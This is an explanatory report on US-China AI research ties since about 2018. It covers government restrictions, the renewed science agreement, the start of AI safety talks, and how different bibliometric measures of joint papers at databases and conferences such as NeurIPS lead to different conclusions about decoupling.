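# US-China AI research ties and AI safety dialogue after decoupling

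## Background: the ties that existed and the policies that strained them

The United States and China are the two largest producers of artificial intelligence (AI) research, and until the late 2010s their scientists wrote a growing number of papers together. In about 2018 both governments began to restrict scientific contact on security grounds. Many observers called the result decoupling, which here means a reduction in research ties rather than trade. It can be deliberate, as when a ministry closes an exchange programme, or defensive, as when a professor drops a lawful project for fear of an investigation. Defensive decisions like the professor's usually leave no public record.

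AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. It became a subject of US-China diplomacy only after research ties had come under strain. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two governments recognized in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI, and they held the first such talks six months later in Geneva.

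Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks, such as those in Geneva, are between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve scholars, former officials, scientists or company staff. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and non-officials.

### The ties at their height

Students and researchers moved mostly from China to the United States. Even in 2023, after several years of tighter visa rules, about 124,350 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, roughly a quarter of the country's international graduate students. A reported 469 American students were in China. Both figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress.

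This movement of people contributed to joint papers, defined here as papers with at least one author at a US institution and one at an institution in mainland China, whatever the authors' nationality. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) cites earlier work that traces a significant share of China's foreign co-authorship to Chinese nationals abroad who write with someone in China. A visa rule can therefore reduce the number of joint papers some years later, even if it does not cover publishing.

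In 2015 Chinese researchers overtook British ones as American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, which argues for more engagement with China, uses US National Science Foundation totals to put the peak at about 55,000 joint papers in 2017. That year, more than a fifth of all US papers with a foreign co-author had a Chinese one. These figures cover all the sciences, and AI is a small part of them.

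In AI, companies mattered as much as universities. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia, which trained many of the people who later led Chinese AI companies. In 2015 four of its researchers introduced residual networks, a way of training much deeper neural networks that the field adopted. All four worked in Beijing, so their paper does not count as a joint US-China paper, although an American company paid for it. Chinese companies also built laboratories in the United States, including one that Baidu opened in Silicon Valley in 2014 under the American computer scientist Andrew Ng.

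The two communities also shared conferences. Machine-learning researchers publish their main results at annual meetings such as NeurIPS and ICML, so a researcher who cannot attend misses the field's main place of publication as well as informal conversation with colleagues. By 2017 the Chinese presence was large enough that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence moved its annual conference to avoid the Chinese New Year.

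### What the two governments did

Decoupling covers measures that work in different ways. Export controls on chips limit which processors a Chinese laboratory can buy, but they do not stop an American from co-writing a paper with someone who works there. Investment rules govern money going into companies. Visa rules, grant conditions and prosecutions affect researchers directly, and several of these came before the chip controls.

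| Date | Measure | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The US adds restrictions and scrutiny to visas for Chinese students and visiting scholars | Research |
| November 2018 | The US Justice Department launches the China Initiative against economic espionage, and ends it in February 2022 | Research |
| October 2019 | The US restricts exports to Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii | Chips and other technology |
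| May 2020 | US Proclamation 10043 bars graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion | Research |
| March 2021 | China adopts its 14th Five-Year Plan, which gives priority to basic research at home while still seeking foreign research ties | Research |
| September 2021 | China's Data Security Law takes effect and makes it harder to share data abroad | Research and business |
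| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and widens the rules a year later | Chips |
| August 2023 | China begins to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | Chips |
| August 2023 | The US orders limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, in force from January 2025 | Investment |
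| December 2024 | The two governments renew their science agreement in narrower form | Research |
| May 2025 | The US State Department threatens to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas | Research |
| October 2025 | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Busan and pause the escalation of tariffs and export restrictions | Trade and supply chains |
| By August 2026 | The Pentagon adds prominent Chinese universities to its research security blacklist | Research |
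| September 2026 | The two governments agree on an AI Dialogue and an incident channel | AI safety |

The easing in trade did not extend to research. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, a law firm's reading of the Busan deal, describes a tentative pause in tariffs and in export and supply-chain restrictions. Less than a year later, *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported the wider blacklist. The list's purpose is research security, which means rules meant to stop foreign governments from misusing or taking research.

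Talks on AI safety went the opposite way. In *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), its account of Xi's visit to Washington, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua lists the AI Dialogue together with a channel through which one government can warn the other of a serious AI incident.

Some universities also pulled back under pressure, which a timeline of laws doesn't show. The Quincy Institute reports that the University of Michigan ended its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after criticism from Congress. It also reports that some Chinese universities quietly discouraged staff from co-writing papers with Americans in sensitive fields. The evidence from China is thinner, and some of the evidence for broader Chinese reluctance is one author's own observation.

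### The Science and Technology Agreement

The US-China Science and Technology Agreement is the formal basis for scientific work between the two governments. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed it on January 31, 1979, weeks after the countries established diplomatic relations. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024) traces its origins using archival records. The Carter administration wanted a technically stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and in July 1978 it sent the heads of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health to Beijing. China had more to gain from the science but insisted on diplomatic relations first, partly to win concessions over Taiwan.

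Beijing sent a draft science agreement on New Year's Day 1979, similar to those it had just signed with France and West Germany. The United States replied two days later, naming seven fields: agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences and engineering. Chinese negotiators resisted the American clauses on intellectual property, correctly pointing out that Chinese law had no basis for them. DeMarco suggests that the text's Chinese origin may explain its unusual breadth, since American science agreements with other countries tend to cover only exchange between governments.

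The agreement is an umbrella agreement that doesn't fund research or require anyone to work together. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the projects fall under about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from influenza to nuclear safety. Universities never needed the agreement to write papers with each other, but many people in both countries took it as a sign that such work was welcome.

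For decades the two governments renewed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement about every five years. Concerns about intellectual property caused the first long delay, from 2016 to 2018. US patent officials had identified more than 400 Chinese patents that were tied to projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without benefit to American firms. The agreement also conflicted with Chinese law. *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), an analysis on the specialist law blog China IPR, explains that the agreement called for equitable sharing of rights, while a Chinese regulation gave the Chinese side ownership of improvements made in China. The regulation outranked the agreement because it came from the State Council, China's cabinet, while a single ministry had negotiated the agreement. The governments extended the old text in January 2018 and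 revised its intellectual property annex later that year.

The next renewal fell due in August 2023, when relations were much worse. Republican lawmakers urged the Biden administration to let the agreement expire. The State Department instead asked Beijing for a six-month extension to "amend and strengthen the terms," according to a spokesperson quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *US seeks to extend China science accord but only briefly for now* (2023). A second six-month extension followed in February 2024, and the agreement lapsed when that extension ended on August 27, 2024. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) puts the lapse a year earlier, but the Congressional Research Service and the State Council of China both record the two extensions.

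On December 13, 2024, officials in Beijing signed a protocol renewing the agreement for five years. They backdated it to August 27 so that there was no formal gap, and it runs to August 2029. CSIS identifies three changes, all of which Washington had sought. The agreement now covers only work between the two governments in the natural sciences. Neither side should "arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse" or threaten visiting researchers, or stop them from leaving the country. An annex requires the two sides to share data from joint projects on reciprocal terms. According to China IPR, technological collaboration also needs advance clearance within the US government.

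The State Department's announcement limits the agreement to basic research and adds that it "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies." The Peninsula's *US, China agree to extend Science and Technology Agreement for five years* (2024) follows the announcement closely. The announcement does not name AI, and neither do the clauses that CSIS quotes from the agreement's text, which the State Department published in April 2025. However, ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* gives AI and quantum computing as examples of what the agreement leaves out, and *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), published in a Chinese state magazine, lists AI and semiconductors.

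That reading is almost certainly right, because the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies includes AI, but it is still an inference from AI's place in that category. The exclusion applies only to projects between government agencies and does not restrict universities or companies. It is also unclear whether it covers government projects on AI safety, since some of that work is basic research by any ordinary definition.

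Specialists disagree about the value of the renewal. The Quincy Institute sees the new text as a model for universities' own partnerships. China IPR calls it a "narrow and weak bridge," though better than nothing, and regrets that it leaves private researchers unprotected. The second view fits the practice better so far, since even CSIS, which supports the agreement, acknowledges that cooperation between the governments remains highly constrained. Hostility in Congress also persists. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, condemned the renewal as an attempt to constrain the next administration. In an April 2026 letter to the State Department about the agreement, the House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated the charge that China is an untrustworthy partner.

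### Three descriptions of what happened

Three accounts of the period compete, and they predict different things.

On the first account, politics cut contact that would otherwise have continued, so the number of joint papers should fall specifically between the US and China. Peng (2026), in *Science in the crosshairs*, gives the newspaper version of this account, in which political friction may be dismantling decades of shared discovery. The best early evidence comes from Wagner and Cai, who counted papers from 2016 to 2021 in Web of Science, a large index of journals. They found that joint US-China papers began to decline in 2019, before the pandemic, while China's joint papers with Europe kept increasing.

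In the second account, ties fell in relative terms while absolute contact persisted. This account relies on the collaboration share, which is joint papers divided by a stated total. If American and Chinese scientists write 50,000 joint papers a year while China's total output doubles from 400,000 to 800,000, joint papers drop from 12.5 to 6.25 percent of Chinese output, even though their number hasn't changed. A similar effect explains part of the real decline. Wagner and Cai found that papers with an American co-author fell from 12 to 8 percent of all Chinese papers over the five years they studied, while Chinese output rose every year.

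The third possibility is a long divergence that began before the policies. As China's universities improved, its scientists had less need of foreign partners, including American ones. The Quincy Institute reports that more than 35 percent of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2000 and fewer than 18 percent in 2023. The timing of the peak also gives this account some support. If the number of joint papers peaked in 2017, the decline began before the China Initiative existed, and papers published in 2018 mostly report work begun in earlier years. A fair test would compare the actual count with the number of joint papers expected if countries of the same size and activity chose partners at random. That baseline rises as China grows, so the two countries' preference for working together can weaken even while the count holds steady.

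Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, complicate the third account. They measured the distance between two countries as

D = 1 − (joint papers ÷ all papers by either country)

so that 0 means the two countries wrote every paper together and 1 means they wrote none together. By this measure the United States and China converged rapidly for decades and diverged only recently, which is hard to square with a slow drift apart since 2000. But the formula has the same weakness as any share. Take 600 American papers and 400 Chinese ones, 50 of them joint: the distance is 0.947. Double the Chinese papers and keep the 50, and it rises to 0.963. The recent divergence therefore fits the second account as well as the first.

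### Why 2021 is an awkward starting line

The year 2021 is a poor baseline, though much of the debate concerns what happened after it, when AI became a central subject of US-China rivalry.

Travel between the two countries had almost stopped. Visas for Chinese students fell in 2020 to about a tenth of their earlier level, according to Wagner and Cai, and China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023. Almost any later count of visitors will therefore look like a recovery compared with 2021, even if it remains far below the 2018 level.

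For papers, the bias runs in the opposite direction, because a series that starts in 2021 leaves out the peak and the first part of the fall. Joint papers had already dropped from 2.71 percent of the world's papers in 2019 to 2.36 percent in 2021. Publication lag also makes changes harder to date. A journal article from 2021 often reports a project planned in 2018 or 2019, and a visa refused in 2021 may not affect journal output until 2023 or later. AI conference papers appear within months, so they reflect changes sooner.

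The pandemic's effects are also hard to separate from those of politics. Wagner and Cai argue that the virus should have hurt China's work with Europe as much as its work with the United States, and it did not. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't rule out the pandemic as a cause of the difference. If US-China research depended more heavily on Chinese scientists who travelled between the two countries, closed borders would have hurt it more, even without political pressure. But the pandemic cannot explain a decline that started in 2019.

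## Publication databases: how many papers the two countries write together

The decline that Wagner and Cai dated to 2019 covers all the sciences, and the trend in AI may differ. The main evidence on AI comes from publication databases, which hold millions of records going back decades. Analysts who use them reach different answers even about the same year. Much of the disagreement comes from how they decide which papers are American or Chinese, which are about AI, and what total to compare the joint papers with.

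### How databases count a joint paper

Databases assign papers to countries by the authors' institutions rather than their nationalities. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, in its *Documentation* for a dataset on cross-border research, gives the example of a paper by authors at New York University, Oxford and Peking University. The paper counts once toward each of the US-China, US-UK and China-UK totals. Adding a second American university to the paper would not change those totals.

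Full counting credits every pair of countries on a paper with the whole paper, so a project with two authors counts as much as one with two hundred. Fractional counting divides the credit. A simple version multiplies the two countries' shares of the author list. If a paper has one American and one Chinese author, it adds ½ × ½, or a quarter of a paper, to the US-China count. If it also has three German authors, it adds 1/5 × 1/5, or one twenty-fifth. If research teams come to include more countries, the fractional count will fall relative to the full count, even if the number of papers with American and Chinese authors stays the same.

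Some scientists hold posts in both countries, and under full counting such a scientist can produce a joint paper alone. The number of researchers who listed both a US and a Chinese affiliation fell by more than 20 percent between 2019 and 2021, according to Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* (2024), which used data from Scopus, a large index owned by the publisher Elsevier. When a scientist stops listing the second post, a joint paper can become a domestic one even if the same people go on doing the same work. This may explain part of any measured decline, and a simple count of joint papers cannot separate it out.

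The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that its counts for recent years are incomplete and that its sources miss many Chinese-language publications. Most of the missing papers presumably have only Chinese authors. If so, the databases understate China's total output and overstate the share of it that has foreign co-authors. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* lists no known country for 39.3 percent of AI papers from 2024. That share jumped in 2024, probably because the underlying records changed. A joint paper is not counted as joint if its Chinese institution is not recorded, so an apparent fall in joint papers in the newest data may be due to missing records.

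### Which papers count as AI

There is no agreed boundary between AI and the rest of computing, or between AI and the sciences that use it. *International collaboration on AI articles, by selected country*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, identifies AI papers using the subject codes that Scopus gives to journals, supplemented by an algorithm. Stanford HAI runs an automated classifier over titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, and matches them against 15,000 computing topics.

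These methods produce very different totals. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. For the same year, the research technology company Digital Science counts 60,000 in its Dimensions database, as reported in Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. The three largest academic datasets on US-China collaboration in AI differ just as widely:

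- AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), used 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021.
- Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, used about 2 million from 1990 to 2021.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, used 1.4 million from 2000 to 2025.

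Counts limited to leading conferences are even smaller. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted 106,622 papers at 13 conferences over 25 years.

Studies that use the same database can also disagree. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses OpenAlex with fractional counting and gives China 35.9 percent of the world's AI papers in 2025 and the United States 12.0 percent. Stanford HAI, also using OpenAlex, gives China 17.8 percent and the United States 7.3 percent for 2024. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from papers whose country is unknown. If those papers are distributed like the known ones, Stanford's figures rise to about 29 and 12 percent.

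The definition of AI research can affect the trend in the collaboration share as well as its level. A broad definition includes much applied work, such as a hospital's test of an image classifier on its own scans. If Chinese teams do more and more of that work without foreign partners, the share will fall faster under a broad definition than under a narrow one.

### How joint papers can rise while their share falls

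The choice of total matters at least as much. The figures below are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China papers | 8,000 | 10,000 | Up |
| All US papers | 50,000 | 80,000 | Up |
| All Chinese papers | 40,000 | 100,000 | Up |
| Chinese papers with any foreign co-author | 16,000 | 18,000 | Up |
| Joint papers as a share of all US papers | 16% | 12.5% | Down |
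| Joint papers as a share of all Chinese papers | 20% | 10% | Down |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author | 50% | 56% | Up |

Here the two countries write a quarter more papers together, and the United States becomes a more important foreign partner for China, but their joint papers make up a smaller share of each country's output. A newspaper could accurately report these figures as either growing collaboration or decoupling.

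Something similar has happened to China's foreign collaboration as a whole. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner 2026), a conference draft by one of the two researchers behind the 2019 finding, counts about 604,000 Chinese papers in Scopus in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. The draft calls this a 54 percent increase, but by its own counts output more than doubled. Purely domestic papers grew from 464,000 to 1.08 million. Papers with a foreign co-author therefore rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, while their share fell from 23 to 18 percent. Wagner warns against treating a falling share as evidence that researchers are withdrawing under political pressure.

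Growth in China's domestic research alone cannot explain the decline in co-authorship with the US. If Chinese scientists had only written more domestic papers, every foreign partner's share of Chinese output would have shrunk in about the same proportion. Scientific American describes an analysis by Springer Nature's team in China, which found that the internationally co-authored share of Chinese papers fell by 7.2 percentage points between 2018 and 2023. The share written with Americans fell by 6.4 points from its peak in 2017, more than for any other country in the analysis. The starting years differ, so the comparison is rough, but the US share appears to account for most of the overall decline. Across science as a whole, co-authorship with the US therefore fell relative to China's other foreign collaborations as well as to its total output.

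### Did AI follow the rest of science?

Joint US-China papers across all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021, their first drop in 28 years, while international papers in general rose by 7 percent, according to Japanese government analysts cited by Nikkei Asia. The Emerging Technology Observatory checked these figures against its own AI data and found that joint AI papers rose by about 3 percent that year. It noted that growth in joint AI papers had slowed while the AI field was booming, and that its sources might not match those of the Japanese analysts.

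The AI Index shows how easily such a result can change. The 2022 edition counted 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, which Feng, in the South China Morning Post, reported as a decline from more than 10,000 the year before. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) also put the growth since 2010 at fivefold. Stanford HAI's next edition of the index put that growth at roughly fourfold and instead found a 2.1 percent increase from 2020 to 2021, the smallest annual rise since 2010. Late additions to the database may account for the reversal, although a change in method could also have contributed.

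For later years the evidence specific to AI is thinner. The 2026 AI Index reports each country's share of publications but has no count of joint US-China papers. The most direct study is by Zhang and colleagues, who divide the period from 2000 to 2025 into four phases:

- 2000 to 2009: a Western-led network with a single center
- 2010 to 2016: China's rise and the emergence of two poles
- 2017 to 2021: peak collaboration under geopolitical strain
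- 2022 to 2025: "strategic bifurcation"

China dominates the network by number of papers, but the United States still has more influence over its structure. Zhang and colleagues argue that political intervention, rather than the internal development of the science, increasingly drives the changes.

The last phase is the best sign that AI did eventually follow. But "bifurcation" describes a whole network, in which many countries may be regrouping around two centers. It does not measure how many papers Americans and Chinese wrote together in a given year. Late records also affect the final year of any such series most.

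Many accounts date the peak to 2019. The phases are compatible with that date, since they put peak collaboration somewhere between 2017 and 2021, but they don't single it out. The clearest source for 2019 is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which covers 74 technologies, of which AI is only a part. In The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025), ASPI describes an analysis of more than 7 million papers in the Web of Science. It uses fractional counting, then corrects for the growth of research by calculating what it calls collaboration intensity:

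intensity = weighted joint papers ÷ √(US output × Chinese output)

The square root gives the geometric mean of the two outputs, which keeps the larger country from dominating the result. For the invented figures above, with whole papers counted instead of fractions, intensity falls from 0.18 to 0.11 while the number of joint papers rises.

ASPI's data show a fall in both the weighted volume and the intensity of US-China collaboration. Volume peaked in 2019, and intensity has been drifting back towards its 2005 level. China produced 13 percent of the world's research in these technologies in 2005, compared with nearly 40 percent now. US scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in slightly more than a quarter, though the United States is still China's largest single partner.

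ASPI concludes that research security policies are having an effect. The timing and the variation between countries fit that conclusion. China's intensity with Britain levelled off from 2021, when the British government tightened its own rules, while its intensity with Italy kept rising, which shows that Chinese growth doesn't automatically reduce intensity with every partner. But timing alone cannot rule out other causes, such as China's deliberate search for new partners. Studies with comparison groups are better suited to separating these causes.

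A 2019 peak has not been proven for AI alone. In data from both the Emerging Technology Observatory and the later AI Index, the number of joint AI papers was still rising slightly in 2021, two years after joint work in critical technologies began to fall.

However large the later decline was, China remained the strongest research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to Digital Science's analysis of AI papers up to 2024 (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) uses the Observatory's data to put joint AI papers at more than 46,000 over a decade, the most of any pair of countries. That averages about 4,600 a year, less than half of the AI Index's figure for 2021. Lower numbers early in the decade explain some of the difference, and different definitions of AI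 probably explain much of the rest.

### Sensitive fields and changed wording

Wagner tested whether research security rules drove the change by sorting Chinese papers into fields with high, medium and low military relevance. After 2018, the internationally co-authored share fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and similar fields, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If the rules had driven the change, the sensitive fields should have lost the most foreign collaboration. Wagner's explanation is that researchers put up with more paperwork and suspicion where a foreign partner is most valuable to them, and let weaker ties go.

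This result is of limited use for measuring collaboration with the United States because it combines all of China's foreign partners. If a computer scientist in Shanghai replaces a co-author in California with one in Singapore, the international share stays the same. ASPI's figures suggest that such substitution has been common.

Wagner then compared samples of computer science abstracts from before and after 2018 to see whether researchers had changed how they describe their work. In papers with a Chinese affiliation, the word "surveillance" became 45 percent less frequent, while it rose by 17 percent worldwide. "Jamming" fell by 51 percent in those papers but rose almost fivefold worldwide. However, "drone" became seven times as frequent in the Chinese papers, and military-related terms as a group rose faster there than in the rest of the world. Wagner calls the results preliminary, and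 changing research topics, rather than concealment, could explain many of them. If authors are avoiding sensitive words, this also affects any classifier that sorts papers by their titles and abstracts.

### The random baseline

Gallo and colleagues estimated how many joint papers to expect from two countries of this size, which none of these shares measures. They used their OpenAlex papers to build a network for each year, in which every country is a point and the link between two countries is weighted by the number of AI papers they wrote together. They built a second set of networks from citations.

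Raw counts of joint papers can mislead. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But those 52 made up almost 15 percent of Tunisia's collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5 percent of Italy's, so Tunisia had the closer tie to France relative to its size.

The baseline is a set of imaginary networks that resemble the real one in two respects. On average, each country keeps its actual number of partner countries and its actual number of collaborations. Everything else is as random as possible. To make that precise, Gallo and colleagues considered every possible network W and looked for the probabilities P(W) that satisfy the two conditions and give the largest value of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

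S = −Σ P(W) ln P(W)

Maximizing entropy means assuming nothing about who works with whom beyond the two facts the model preserves. The solution gives each country two parameters. The first, x, mainly governs how many partners it has, and the second, y, how many papers it writes with them. The chance that countries i and j write w papers together, for any w of at least 1, is then proportional to

xᵢxⱼ(yᵢyⱼ)ʷ

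Gallo and colleagues fitted these parameters separately for each year and drew 500 random networks from the result. The average number of US-China papers across the 500 is the expected number. They then calculated a z-score, which expresses the gap between the real and expected numbers in standard deviations:

z = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the model predicts 6,000 joint papers, with a standard deviation of 6,000, and the two countries write 5,000. Then z is about −0.17. Some years later they write 9,000, but both countries have become so active internationally that the model predicts 15,000, with a standard deviation of 15,000. Joint papers have risen by 80 percent, but z has fallen to −0.4 because the predicted number rose faster.

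The standard deviations in this example are large because, under the model's formula, the standard deviation for two very active countries is about as big as the expected number of joint papers. The actual number cannot drop below zero, so z can hardly go below −1, however little the two countries cooperate. The score can show that a tie is weakening, but it cannot reach −2, the level that would usually count as significantly weak. Gallo and colleagues recognized that the model exaggerates random variation and repeated the analysis in two other ways. In one, they used a regression to remove the variation that comes from countries' totals differing between random networks. In the other, they shuffled links while keeping each country's total fixed. Both supported the main findings.

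The number of AI papers that US and Chinese researchers wrote together rose steadily from the 1990s, and since 2008 the two countries have produced more joint papers than any other pair. But the expected number was higher and grew faster, so the shortfall widened between 2000 and 2021. Researchers in each country also cited the other's work more every year, but the increase was smaller than expected.

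Gallo and colleagues also counted the partners each country worked with significantly more than expected, meaning an average z-score above 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States and China did not meet this threshold with each other. The United States had 46 such partners on several continents. China had 17, mostly neighbors or countries with strong historical connections, such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

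This is the strongest evidence for a long divergence that began well before the policies of 2018. It also avoids the main weakness of collaboration shares, which fall as purely domestic Chinese research grows, because its baseline depends on how much each country collaborates abroad. But the finding conflicts with that of Kitajima and Okamura, who found, using a share-based distance measure across all of science, that the two countries grew closer for decades. The fields and methods both differ, and it is not clear which difference matters more.

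Gallo and colleagues interpret the gap as the two countries "holding back," but their other results suggest a less political reading. Most of the largest AI producers have been diverging from one another, and so have the largest producers within Europe, where no comparable rivalry exists. As research systems grow, they may spread their collaboration over more and smaller partners. If so, part of the US-China shortfall would appear between any two large research countries. A fairer test would be whether the US-China gap widened faster than the gaps between other large producers.

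Although the paper appeared in April 2026, its dataset includes AI papers only up to 2021 and papers citing them up to 2023. It therefore cannot show whether the chip controls of 2022, the end of the pandemic or the boom in large language models changed the trend.

Among other countries, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. *Network Evolution and National Interests* (2026), a later paper by Wagner and Cai on all of science, finds that researchers worldwide kept drawing China into the core of the global network. These mixed shifts help to reconcile that finding with the polarization that Gallo and colleagues describe, because China can become more central through its ties with dozens of countries while its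 tie with the United States falls behind.

### Are joint papers better papers?

The harm from a decline depends partly on how valuable the joint papers were. AlShebli and colleagues studied how often other researchers cited them. They assigned each paper to the last author's country, since the last author usually heads the laboratory, and counted it as joint if it also had a co-author in the other country. They then compared each joint paper's citations over the first two years with those of papers from the same year that had the same team size and last-author institution but no co-author in the other country.

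Chinese-led papers with an American co-author drew more citations than matched papers without one throughout 2000–2021. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade of that period but was associated with a significant gain in citations in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science. It remained when AlShebli and colleagues compared only papers with the same last author, counted citations over five years, or excluded citations from the home country.

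Joint papers were also more likely to appear at the five leading AI conferences studied. Reviewers there do not see authors' names, so the authors' fame probably does not fully explain the difference, and the joint papers were probably better on average.

This does not show that collaboration made the papers better, because researchers choose which projects to share. A professor with ten ideas may call a colleague abroad about the best two, and in a comparison of that professor's papers, the quality of those ideas would look like an effect of the collaboration. The co-authors also differ from typical scientists. AlShebli and colleagues found that 54 percent of the papers by China-based AI scientists who had moved from the United States had a US-based co-author, against 3 percent for similar scientists who had not. For US-based scientists, the share of papers with a China-based co-author was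 42 percent among those who had moved from China and 1.5 percent among similar scientists who had not. Those who had moved also tended to be more experienced, more productive and more cited. Matching papers by institution and team size doesn't remove that advantage, and matching by last author removes it only for one member of the team.

Policy should also be judged by the value of the joint papers that restrictions prevent, rather than by the value of the average joint paper. Citation averages cannot show whether the prevented papers are weaker ones, as Wagner's account of researchers giving up their less valuable ties implies, or excellent projects that a cautious university stopped.

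The United States' most cited AI collaborations were with China, while China's collaborations with the United States drew fewer citations than its work with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada. These results are evidence against a common assumption in Washington that China gains more from the relationship. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may therefore have more to lose, but they call this analysis exploratory, and their data end before large language models transformed the field.

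### Where the totals make the difference

| Source | Papers covered | Last year | Joint papers compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI | 2021 | The previous year's count | Up 2.1% |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | AI | 2021 | The previous year's count | Up about 3% |
| Gallo and colleagues | AI | 2021 | A random baseline | Further below expectation since 2000 |
| Ellis | AI | 2024 | Other countries' papers with the US | China still first |
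| Scientific American | All science | 2023 | All Chinese papers | Down 6.4 points since 2017 |
| The Strategist | 74 critical technologies | 2024 | The geometric mean of both outputs | Drifting back to the 2005 level |

The sources that rank partners all show that the United States and China still do more research together than almost any other two countries. Those that adjust for the two countries' growth all show that the tie has weakened. They differ mainly on when the weakening began. It began in the early 2000s when measured against a random baseline. Joint work peaked in 2017 as a share of Chinese papers, and its volume in critical technologies peaked in 2019. The number of joint AI papers was still rising in 2021.

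A first-place ranking for the US and China in jointly written AI papers after 2021 is weak evidence against decoupling. In the AI Index's data for 2010 to 2021, the two countries wrote 2.5 times as many AI papers together as the next pair, Britain and China. Their total could have fallen by more than half after 2021 and still ranked first if the other pairs' totals did not grow.

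## Leading AI conferences: joint papers, attendance and the 2026 sanctions dispute

Publication databases contain little firm evidence on joint AI papers after 2021, but conference records cover later years. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, partly because a journal can take a year or more to decide on a paper and few researchers in a fast-moving field will wait that long. Universities also pay attention to these conferences, and CSRankings, a widely used ranking of computer science departments, counts papers at the leading ones. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, was introduced in a 2017 NeurIPS paper.

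Machine-learning researchers treat NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as their leading conferences. NeurIPS began in 1987 with about 600 scientists and 90 papers. In 2026 it accepted 7,896 papers to its main track, while ICML accepted 6,352 and ICLR accepted 5,355, according to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026).

Databases designed around journals handle conference papers badly. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the usual databases omit or misrecord papers from two of the main general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They therefore downloaded 20,549 papers from the conferences' websites and extracted the authors' institutions from the files. This avoids most of the gaps in database records, but it covers only a few thousand elite papers a year, and the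 ties behind those papers may differ from those behind ordinary ones.

### Joint papers at NeurIPS

In January 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that it had counted 141 joint papers among the 5,290 at NeurIPS in 2025, compared with 134 among 4,497 in 2024. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) rounds the 2025 share to 3 percent. The share fell from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.7 percent in 2025, because the number of joint papers grew by 5 percent while the total number of papers grew by 18 percent.

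Neither change is large enough to establish a trend. The count rose by seven, but chance alone can move a count of about 140 by a dozen in either direction. The fall in the share is also within the range of chance. The two years do show that joint work continued at a low and roughly steady level at the field's largest conference well after the chip controls of 2022.

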